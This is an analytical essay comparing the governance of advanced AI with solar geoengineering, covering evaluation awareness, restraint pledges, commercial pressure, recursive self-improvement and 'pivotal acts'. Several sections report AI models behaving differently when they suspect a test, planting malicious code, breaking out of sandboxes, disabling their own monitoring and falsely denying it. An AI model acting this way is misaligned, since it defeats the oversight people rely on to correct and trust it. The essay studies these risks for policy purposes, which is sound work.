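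Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed apart from a single jump. That argument fails once the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A rival government that followed only public products would therefore have underestimated the company's progress.

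Reading Anthropic's public statements would not have fully solved the problem either. In August the company said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that an early-warning threshold had already been passed.

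The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. A treaty to slow AI might depend on that kind of check.

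Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, and the same problem would arise between countries. The data that would best show a rival how fast a developer is moving might also help the rival catch up. One solution is to show the evidence only to a few auditors or officials, who then publish their verdict, as METR did. But the Chinese government might not accept the verdict of an American organisation that depends on American companies for access. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

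Some evidence suggests that evaluators can remain independent under these conditions. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but had not redacted any of it. This should somewhat reassure readers who already trust METR, but a hostile government would probably want to send its own inspectors.

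### Testing a model that suspects a test

Even with full access to a model, evaluators would have to test how it tends to behave, and the model may recognise the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), published in April by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes a method that covers both problems. The researchers gave models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company. They examined whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell an evaluation from real use.

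By December the institute was more worried. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some were weakening faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

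A model that considers this possibility may not believe it, and may behave the same way whether or not it does. Anthropic's own tests provide some evidence that the suspicion matters. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made in 43 per cent of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

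A hypothetical example shows why the size of the effect matters. Suppose a model would act dangerously in 10 per cent of real situations of a certain kind, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of evaluations, the testers will see dangerous behaviour in only:

0.04 × 10% = 0.4%

They would see about four cases in 1,000 tests and underestimate the danger by a factor of 25. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way.

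Asking the model is not a reliable alternative. In July 2026 an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to plant malicious code in real people's software during one of the institute's security tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the incident in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

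A government inspecting a rival's AI could have the model, the code and the owner's full cooperation, and still not know what the AI would do when the stakes were high, because it might behave differently under observation. Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) doesn't have this problem, because a droplet scatters light the same way whether or not a satellite is overhead.

### Promises of restraint

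If others cannot observe an actor's intentions, the actor has to make promises they can believe. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. A private assurance requires no sacrifice, so an aggressive government would give one as readily as a peaceful government would. A costly signal is meant to be more convincing, and governments can send one in several ways.

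A government could make a public pledge, knowing that breaking it would damage its reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a dominant country would care less about what others thought. A government could also spend money now, whatever it does later, but this wouldn't distinguish a peaceful government from an aggressive one, which would pay at least as much. If a preventive war would cost either kind of government $100 billion, the peaceful one would pay up to $100 billion to avoid it. The aggressive one would pay more, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to dominate everyone later. Committing to pay in the future, whatever happens, fails for the same reason.

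Patell and Guest think a more promising method is a cost that the government recovers if it keeps its word. The United States could place assets in escrow with a third party, which would keep or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Suppose it deposits $500 billion. Breaking the promise is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the deposit multiplied by the chance of losing it. The table illustrates this with invented figures in billions of dollars.

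| | Today | After AI has given it a large lead |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the promise | 200 | 5,000 |
| Deposit | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of losing the deposit | 90% | 30% |
| Expected penalty | 450 | 150 |
| Net result of breaking the promise | −250 | +4,850 |

The deposit deters an aggressive government today but not later, mainly because the prize is then 25 times larger. The penalty is also less certain by then, since a country with overwhelming power might take its assets back by force. To still deter that government, the deposit would have to exceed $5 trillion ÷ 0.3, or about $16.7 trillion, which is more than half of current annual US GDP. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A promise would have to bind the United States once it had the AI, when a penalty that looks enormous now might hardly matter to it.

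They suggest a clever deposit that the United States could still use. It could keep many of its AI chips in another country and operate them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. To prevent this, the United States would have to attack its rival and the host at the same time. But the threat of losing the chips would be a much weaker deterrent if they had already helped design the weapons the United States needed.

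The type shift problem is that the government itself may change. A sincere promise from today's leaders may not bind their successors, and the prospect of dominance might change today's leaders too. If each new administration had a 90 per cent chance of being restrained, the chance that five in a row would be restrained is about 59 per cent (0.9⁵). Appointing officials with a record of restraint would help only until somebody replaced them. Laws that gave Congress more control over first strikes and covert operations might last longer, though a future Congress could repeal them.

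### Removing the option

A government could make the threatening act impossible, so that its guarantee doesn't depend on its future motives. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the government could build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, or systems that refuse to use such abilities even when their operators ask.

Both are technically difficult, and rivals would have to check that they had worked. Developers cannot yet make an AI refuse reliably, and anyone with its weights can cheaply undo much of its refusal training. An AI that would never attack another country might still help build a successor that would, or make a scientific discovery that others turned into a weapon. Designing AIs to preserve the restriction in every later generation could make mistakes impossible to correct.

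Another idea is an "active shield", a weapon that could fire only in response to an attack. Armed forces already accept some restrictions of this kind, such as electronic locks on nuclear weapons, but those locks prevent unauthorised use by individuals, and the government can still order a first strike. Patell and Guest consider active shields speculative, and think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty at present.

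Restraint may still be useful, because a rival does not need complete reassurance. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to threaten the rival's survival. The overall chance is:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15

In the earlier invented game, the rival would strike first only if it put this chance above 60 per cent. Even a weak promise might keep the chance below that level, and the promise might need to last only until the rival caught up or the two sides reached an agreement. But as the American lead became obvious, the first two doubts would disappear and the chance would rise to 50 per cent. The promise would then matter much more, but the shift in power would also make it harder to believe.

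A promise to limit SAI would be easier to rely on. If a country promised to cool the planet by no more than 0.3°C, others could monitor its aircraft, and the countries that hosted its airbases could close them if it broke the promise. Sanctions would still hurt the country after it started, because cooling the planet would not have made it much stronger.

A developer planning a pivotal act could not even make the promise that Patell and Guest have in mind, never to use its AI against its rivals, because it plans to do so. It could promise only to disable its rivals' projects once and then stop. The rivals would have to believe this before the act, while they could still resist.

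## A general-purpose and commercial technology

A country can make a precise promise to limit SAI because SAI does only one thing. Baum could reduce the dilemma to one decision, whether to inject particles into the stratosphere. The owner of a powerful AI never faces a single decision like that, because a model that could attack a rival's data centre can also write software and design drugs. Customers would pay well for the software and drugs, but hardly anyone pays to cool the planet.

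### No first flight

Even with SAI, it is slightly unclear when deployment starts, because a large enough experiment is a small deployment. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, already launches weather balloons carrying sulphur dioxide. But governments could agree on a limit in tonnes a year, and an operator that exceeded it would clearly have started deployment.

A model comes into use gradually. The developer's own researchers usually try it first, then outside testers, then paying customers. The developer may keep training it after release or connect it to new tools, so its abilities can keep changing. Its owner could use it for a pivotal act at any of these stages, including before the public has heard of it. A law that requires approval before release, such as the proposed MONITOR Act, would therefore require a check at a time that may have little to do with when a pivotal act would happen.

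Development is also hard to separate from deployment. When a company searches its own software for flaws with a new model, it is testing the model and using it at the same time. It also learns how well the model would do against somebody else's software.

This makes it easier for an actor to hide its preparations. To prepare for SAI on the scale that Smith and Wagner priced, a state would need 95 special tankers by the fifteenth year, which would have little other use. To prepare for a pivotal act, a company would mostly do what AI companies do anyway. It would buy chips, train better models and make them good at computer security, and its customers would pay for much of this. An outsider who saw all this would have no more reason to suspect the company than its competitors. In the earlier invented game, the rival at least knew that the first mover had not yet deployed, but a real government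 might not know this.

### Banning only the dangerous use

One answer is to allow the technology and forbid its harmful use. Governments tried this with the environment in the 1977 ENMOD treaty, which prohibits "hostile" modification that has widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Just Security's *As Solar Geoengineering Enters its Startup Phase* notes that no state has ever lodged a complaint of a violation and that it is unclear whether solar geoengineering would count as hostile. A country might cool the planet to save its own harvests and dry out a neighbour's without meaning any harm.

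With SAI, governments could avoid arguing about motives by banning the injections themselves, and they would lose only the cooling. A ban on powerful AI would also block its other uses, such as writing software and developing drugs.

Many technologies are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both good and harmful ends. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, mention the terrorist group ISIS driving Toyota pick-up trucks, and armies flying drones from DJI, a company that opposes military use of its products. They think AI differs in degree because it lets people without much skill carry out sophisticated attacks, allows attackers to work on a much larger scale and may create new ways to do harm. In one experiment they cite, researchers showed that drug-discovery AI, which predicts which molecules are toxic so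 that chemists can avoid them, could be used to design toxic molecules instead.

A developer can try to filter out harmful requests, but they may look just like harmless ones. Suppose people ask an AI to find security flaws a million times a day, and ten of the requests come from attackers. A filter that judges 99 per cent of requests correctly would stop nearly all ten. It would also stop this many harmless ones:

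0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

Only about one blocked request in 1,000 would come from an attacker, so the developer would face constant pressure to loosen the filter. The developer could also switch the filter off for its own staff, so a rule against pivotal acts would have to bind the developer above all.

### Four older technologies

The RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer argues that none matches AI as a whole, and that the useful comparison depends on a few features. The table gives Vermeer's assessments of the four technologies, with genetic engineering as it stood in the 1970s. The last two columns extend the same tests to SAI and today's most advanced AI.

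| Feature | Nuclear | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | SAI | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Barely | Yes |
| Expensive or difficult to enter | Yes | Less over time | No | No | Yes, for a large programme | Yes, for now |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Aircraft | Chips, but not model weights |

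Advanced AI looks most like nuclear technology by these tests. Vermeer thinks something like the International Atomic Energy Agency might suit an AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that inspectors can find. Such a body would have to assure other countries that they could share the benefits without building their own advanced AI. Governments made a similar offer with nuclear power in the 1950s. That offer probably helped some countries towards nuclear weapons, but it also produced much of today's system for preventing their spread. An SAI agreement would not need such an offer, because no country could keep the cooling from others.

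If powerful AI became cheap to build, it would be more like encryption, which Vermeer uses as a cautionary tale. Until the 1970s, only the American government had much use for encryption. When academics invented methods that anyone could use, intelligence officials tried to limit their spread, and the government later restricted exports of strong encryption as a munition. Then banks, hospitals and online shops began to depend on it, and American software firms lost sales to foreign competitors. The government dropped most of the restrictions within a few years of a critical report in 1996. Determined users abroad had obtained strong encryption anyway, and weak versions made to satisfy the export rules left security holes that still cause problems.

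The table has no row for money, yet money was a major reason those controls failed. This seems to me the table's biggest gap as a comparison of AI with SAI.

Genetic engineering shows how restraint can work when less money is at stake. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for restarting them. Vermeer attributes the success partly to the small number of researchers and the narrow, technical nature of the risk. SAI research is also still a small field. But when campaigners published a letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, even many of its signatories ignored it. Vermeer thought a frightening incident might change the outcome, but the break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026 did not stop the race.

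### The money in each field

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government-backed funder, has one of the world's largest programmes on cooling the climate, for which it announced about £57 million in 2024. The largest private investment is in Stardust Solutions, which is developing its own reflective particles. The table compares these sums with spending by large technology companies.

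| Money | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's programme | £56.8 million ($77 million) | Announced in 2024, spread over several years |
| Stardust's largest funding round | $60 million | October 2025 |
| All known funding for solar geoengineering | $267 million | Up to the end of 2025 |
| Infrastructure spending by five technology companies | Up to $828 billion | 2026 |
| Future spending committed by five technology companies | More than $3 trillion | October 2026 |

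SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* gives the total for solar geoengineering, and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026) gives the estimate of 2026 spending. At the top of that estimate, the five companies would spend $267 million in just under three hours.

*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes its total from Bloomberg's count for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. 凤凰网科技 breaks the sum down into $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Some of the contracts last for decades, and some have nothing to do with AI, such as Alphabet's and Amazon's payments for licensed content, so comparing the whole sum with one year of climate research would be misleading. Yearly figures give a fairer comparison. Solar geoengineering received about $44 million a year from 2021 to 2025,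 and the companies' planned spending for 2026 is nearly 19,000 times as large.

Companies stay out of SAI because they would struggle to find paying customers, not because of the cost. The 15-year programme that Smith and Wagner priced at about $36 billion would cost roughly three weeks of the technology companies' spending, even after adjusting for inflation. But a company that cooled the planet could not withhold the cooling from people who refused to pay, so most people would free-ride. An AI company can cut off customers who don't pay.

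Make Sunsets has tried to get round this by selling "cooling credits" to anyone willing to pay for a balloon launch. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that the company had 13 months of cash left in December 2026.

### Why AI companies are less reluctant

A company can gain by hurrying even when the world would lose far more. Suppose an AI company could release a model now or test it for another six months. Waiting would cost it $10 billion in profit, because customers would go to a rival. Releasing now adds a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, say $500 billion. The expected losses are:

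world: 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

company: 0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion

The company expects to lose $5 billion and gain $10 billion, so it releases the model, although the total expected damage is ten times its gain. These figures are invented, and a company whose staff feared for their own lives might be more careful. A geoengineering company in the same position would gain almost nothing by hurrying, because no buyer is waiting, so even its small share of the harm would be a good reason to hold back. That would change if a government offered $10 billion to the first company with a working system.

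So far, people in solar geoengineering have mostly held back. Harvard gave up a small stratospheric experiment in 2024 after years of controversy. ARIA's *Community engagement* says that an independent committee can approve an outdoor experiment only once it is satisfied that the project has consulted local people. ARIA reports that by June 2026 only one of its projects, on thickening sea ice, had carried out an outdoor experiment with the agency's money. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have banned solar geoengineering.

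Lack of revenue is only part of the explanation, since many scientists also fear the side effects and many members of the public dislike the idea. But no large industry depends on SAI for income, so a government can refuse or delay it without putting many people out of work.

AI companies have taken on spending commitments that make delay expensive. Nearly half of Meta's commitments of more than $800 billion are for data centre leases that have not yet begun, the longest of which it will pay off over 30 years. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* put Alphabet's commitments at about $900 billion in July, and they rose to more than $1 trillion in October. Companies that owe this much will find it hard to support a long halt, whatever they think of the danger.

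Investors could still force a slowdown. Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than they bring in, and fears about AI spending helped wipe $1 trillion off the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100. But a company short of cash might release its next model sooner to reassure shareholders.

### Business and military interest in geoengineering

The contrast is less complete than it appears from these sums. Stardust has raised $75 million, or 28 per cent of all known spending on solar geoengineering by the end of 2025. SRM360's *What's New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?* finds that this exceeds the contribution of any government or philanthropist. (ARIA's full budget is slightly larger, but SRM360 excludes the agency's unallocated money and some related projects, such as ice thickening.) Some of the enthusiasm for solar geoengineering has the same origin as the enthusiasm for AI. Geoengineering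 Monitor's *Who Funds and Who Pays* (2026), a campaign group's report, highlights a finding that most private funders have strong ties to the technology industry.

Stardust lacks customers and hopes to sell to governments. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that the company has hired a Washington lobbying firm as it seeks rules for the technology and possible government contracts. Stardust describes its work as research and development, not deployment, and its chief executive has promised not to deploy without governments' approval, which is more restraint than most AI companies offer. Still, a company that owned the patent on an approved particle would profit every year that the flights continued, so it would have a reason to argue against phasing them out. Future competitors might not make the same promise, and Just Security warns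 that they could operate from the high seas, outside any country's territory.

Armed forces might also pay for SAI, though it would act too slowly to make a good weapon. From 1967 to 1972 the United States secretly seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to lengthen the rainy season and wash out enemy supply routes, and the scandal led to ENMOD. But cloud seeding is a poor guide to SAI. Lazard (2026) notes in *Planetary Power* that people often treat weather modification as a separate subject because it works over much shorter periods.

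The strategic military interest that Möller and Young describe is more plausible. An expert in SRM360's *Should SRM be seen as a security issue* points out that security interests have already co-opted AI and nuclear technology, and asks who can rule out the same for solar geoengineering. Money would not be an obstacle, since Smith and Wagner's programme would cost about a quarter of 1 per cent of US military spending. The reluctance around SAI could therefore disappear quickly if a major power decided it had to get the technology before its rivals.

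### Chips as a point of control

One advantage for anyone who wants to restrain AI is that a handful of companies supply the hardware. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print their finest features. A few governments acting together could limit how many chips the world makes and who receives them. The United States has already restricted exports of advanced chips to protect its lead.

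Vermeer argues that governments have generally found physical things much easier to control than knowledge or software. This is why attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrate on fissile material, tests and missiles. SAI could similarly be controlled through its aircraft and engines.

Stopping the sale of high-altitude tankers would inconvenience hardly anyone, while a limit on AI chips would affect hospitals, banks and universities as well as dangerous projects. The limit would also meet organised resistance. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that the five technology companies, together with Nvidia and Broadcom, had agreed to buy $1.7 trillion of chips, memory and other goods. Much of the industry's home government supports keeping chips from a foreign rival, but limiting the industry itself would mean cancelling some of those orders.

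If people could build dangerous models on ordinary computers, governments would face something like the encryption problem, with far higher stakes. Chip limits are therefore most useful while advanced AI still needs huge data centres, which is also when the companies building those centres could lose the most from the limits.

### Which lessons carry over

The arguments about legitimacy still apply despite both differences, because people endangered by an act have the same claim to be heard whether or not the actor profits and whether or not the technology has other uses.

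The unilateralist's curse also applies to AI, but it understates the problem because it covers only actors who mean well. A company may go ahead with a risky system that it thinks is slightly bad for the world, because the profit outweighs that harm for the company. The danger would then come from the profit motive as well as from companies' errors, so sharing information would not be enough to correct it.

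Governments could wait for an unmistakable first step with SAI, but not with AI. They would have to base AI rules on things they can observe earlier, such as large chip purchases and very large training runs, and also require developers to report how they use models internally. Such rules would apply to many harmless projects, whereas a government regulating SAI can leave research alone and forbid flights above a certain size.

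Nobody has yet deployed SAI, but that is also not a good reason to expect AI developers to hold back. The pivotal act itself is a partial exception, since no customer would order it and the company might lose its business or its leaders might go to jail. If the act removed a real danger, everyone would benefit whether or not they had paid, as with SAI. But the company would also get rid of its competitors, a reward that SAI does not offer.

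The bigger difference is who will have the means. No country has a fleet of SAI tankers, partly because there has been no market for them. But companies will build the most capable AI they can because people will pay to use it, so a company that had firmly decided against a pivotal act might still end up with most of what it would need to carry one out.

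## Systems that speed their own development and act

A company that builds powerful AI can use it to develop its next model, which could widen its lead over competitors. The company would also depend on a system that sometimes does things nobody asked for. Stratospheric sulphate, by contrast, does not help anyone build the next aircraft and has no aims of its own.

### The feedback loop

AI research consists largely of thinking up ideas, writing code and running experiments. If AI does some of this faster, the next model arrives sooner and can do more of the work. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The process also slows as people use up the easy improvements, because each later one takes more work.

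Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to build. It doubles the speed of research, but the next generation needs 1.5 times as much work. The next generation then takes:

12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months

If the pattern continues, the following two generations take about 7 and 5 months. But if each generation needs three times as much work as the last, development times rise from 12 months to 18 and then 27. Solar geoengineering also has diminishing returns, since each extra tonne of sulphate cools the planet less than the one before, but it does not speed its own development.

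The work that people still do may also slow the loop. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. If AI does nine-tenths of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole job takes 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19 of the old time, which is about five times as fast. Even an instantaneous AI could not make it more than ten times as fast. Experiments also need chips, and faster thinking alone does not produce them.

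For these reasons, doubling the pace of progress would be a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to achieve it. A model's ability depends on both computing power and algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives these equal weight, tripling the rate takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. After allowing for other assumptions and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra guesses that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff have informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

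### What happens to a three-month lead

A lead can grow, hold or shrink depending on how much AI speeds up each developer and how quickly ideas spread. Suppose one developer is three months ahead, measured in months of progress at the old pace. Each month both developers make progress, and the follower also closes part of the gap by reading papers, hiring the leader's staff, studying its products or stealing its secrets. The next month's lead is:

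lead × (1 − share of the gap closed) + leader's pace − follower's pace

The table shows the result after a year, with invented figures.

| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Share of the gap closed each month | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | 3 months |
| 2 | 1 | None | 15 months |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 8 months |
| 2 | 1 | One third | 3 months |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | Under 1 month |

If a leader doubles its pace of development while its rival's pace stays the same, it gains a year on the rival, but only if none of its ideas leak. If the rival learns those ideas quickly enough, the lead doesn't grow at all. If both speed up equally, even a slow leak nearly eliminates the lead.

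The table keeps each developer's pace fixed, but in a feedback loop the pace rises with ability. Suppose both developers follow the same accelerating path, three months apart, and learn nothing from each other. The follower is always three months behind, but the gap in ability grows because it equals the leader's progress over the last three months. At ten times the old pace, that is 30 months of ordinary progress. A lead that looks stable to outsiders could therefore become large enough for a pivotal act.

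The leader has some control over this. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that labs can use new models internally before releasing them. A company that did so for six months would keep the speed-up to itself during that time, whereas selling the model immediately would also speed up its rivals' research. Anthropic's reason for redacting evidence from METR's report suggests that the company thinks some of its lead consists of ideas that others could copy.

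### Mixed evidence from three companies

The best evidence that the loop has started is METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, by a factor of 1.9 on its main measurement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. It saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

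The result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest rate of progress the company sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10 the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

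OpenAI estimates that the agents' success rate without help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the agents may have improved less than the rise in these rates would imply.

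The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' judgement. The researchers sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is right, agents began to contribute ideas as well as labour within a single model generation.

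According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The lab's Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, but the lab credited extra computing power and investment. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on November 29. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the gains came after October or the lab's earlier measurements missed them.

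The three companies also measured different things. OpenAI notes that an agent that finishes twice as many tasks does not make a lab twice as fast. METR estimated the pace of progress, which matters more here, but its estimate covers one company and mostly tasks with clear answers. AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic by late 2026, but nobody had shown that every leading lab was accelerating at the same rate.

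### Less time to respond

The debate over SAI usually assumes that governments will have years to respond while the fleet and the cooling grow, but they might not have that long with AI. Suppose a catastrophic AI is four years away at the current pace of progress and a treaty takes three years to negotiate. Governments would finish the treaty a year before the AI arrives. If the pace doubles, the AI arrives after two years, a year before the treaty. If the pace is twice the current one in the first year and four times in the second, the AI arrives after 18 months. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, notes that some economic models predict much more extreme acceleration, with many years of progress in months.

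Forecasting AI progress has already become difficult. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January forecast, in which Cotra's central guess was that by December the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. In January, the best model managed tasks of about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. But METR's uncertainty ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, because it was running out of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. Governments that planned to act when a test score reached some threshold could find that the score had become too imprecise to use.

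They might also struggle to slow AI down by degrees, the way an SAI operator could lower the dose. In August, OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra model after finding signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59 per cent. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. Some of that work may have been harmless, but restricting one model would not necessarily slow a company's research much.

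### When the AI exceeds its instructions

A country that injects aerosols may badly misjudge the effects, but the sulphate would not try to evade a limit on the dose or prevent the operator from stopping the flights.

Developers train an AI agent to get results, and it may learn to pursue them in ways they did not want. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes modern AI as "grown more than designed".

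The developers' own reports from 2026 give several examples. Besides breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure in July. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In October it disclosed that two internal agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents had treated routine instructions as permission, and that one falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

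Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had dismissed evidence that their environment was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

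None of these cases required an AI that wanted power for itself. Excessive persistence alone would make an agent dangerous in a pivotal act, because its task would be to stop other people's projects against their will. It might disable a hospital's computers because they shared a network with a target, or treat its operator's second thoughts as an obstacle to overcome.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic weakened the barriers around its models. The share of scenarios in which the model used files or credentials from outside the permitted area fell from 39 per cent with Mythos 5 to 3.1 per cent with Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 also identified the scenario as a possible test more often, so its behaviour in real use may differ.

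Even 3.1 per cent would be a lot for a long operation. If a pivotal act put the AI in 100 equally tempting situations, and it exceeded its permissions independently in 3.1 per cent of them, the chance that it never did so would be:

0.969¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04

An operator who could not reverse the act would have to worry more about the worst lapse than the average one, even if most of the lapses are minor and real situations offer less temptation than Anthropic's scenarios.

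The operator would also be using the system people had the least experience with, because the AI able to overcome all the others would be the developer's newest. A developer three months ahead that spent two of them on testing would have one month left to act, and the faster AI progressed, the more its rivals would advance during each month of testing. Earlier models might have done much of the new one's design, so fewer people would understand how it worked.

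Pachocki warned in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". A common check is to read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but Pachocki said this was becoming less reliable because advanced models can manipulate that text or complete complicated tasks without writing any. Yet Pachocki's strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to build defences against dangerous AI, which Kahn calls circular. The case for a pivotal act has the same difficulty, since both rely on building more AI that nobody can fully control in order to protect people from such AI.

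### Whether a narrow system would be safer

One reply is that the AI need not be general. A system built for one task might have no understanding of politics or human psychology, and so no means of deceiving its operators. According to Arbital, the central question about limited AI is which pivotal act an AI could perform while being much safer to build than a general one.

A safe AI that cannot perform a pivotal act is easy to design. Arbital's examples include Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. A more ambitious example is a sealed system that searches for proofs of theorems chosen in advance. A separate program checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. This gives the AI almost no way to influence anyone, but nobody has found a way to use that knowledge to stop a reckless developer.

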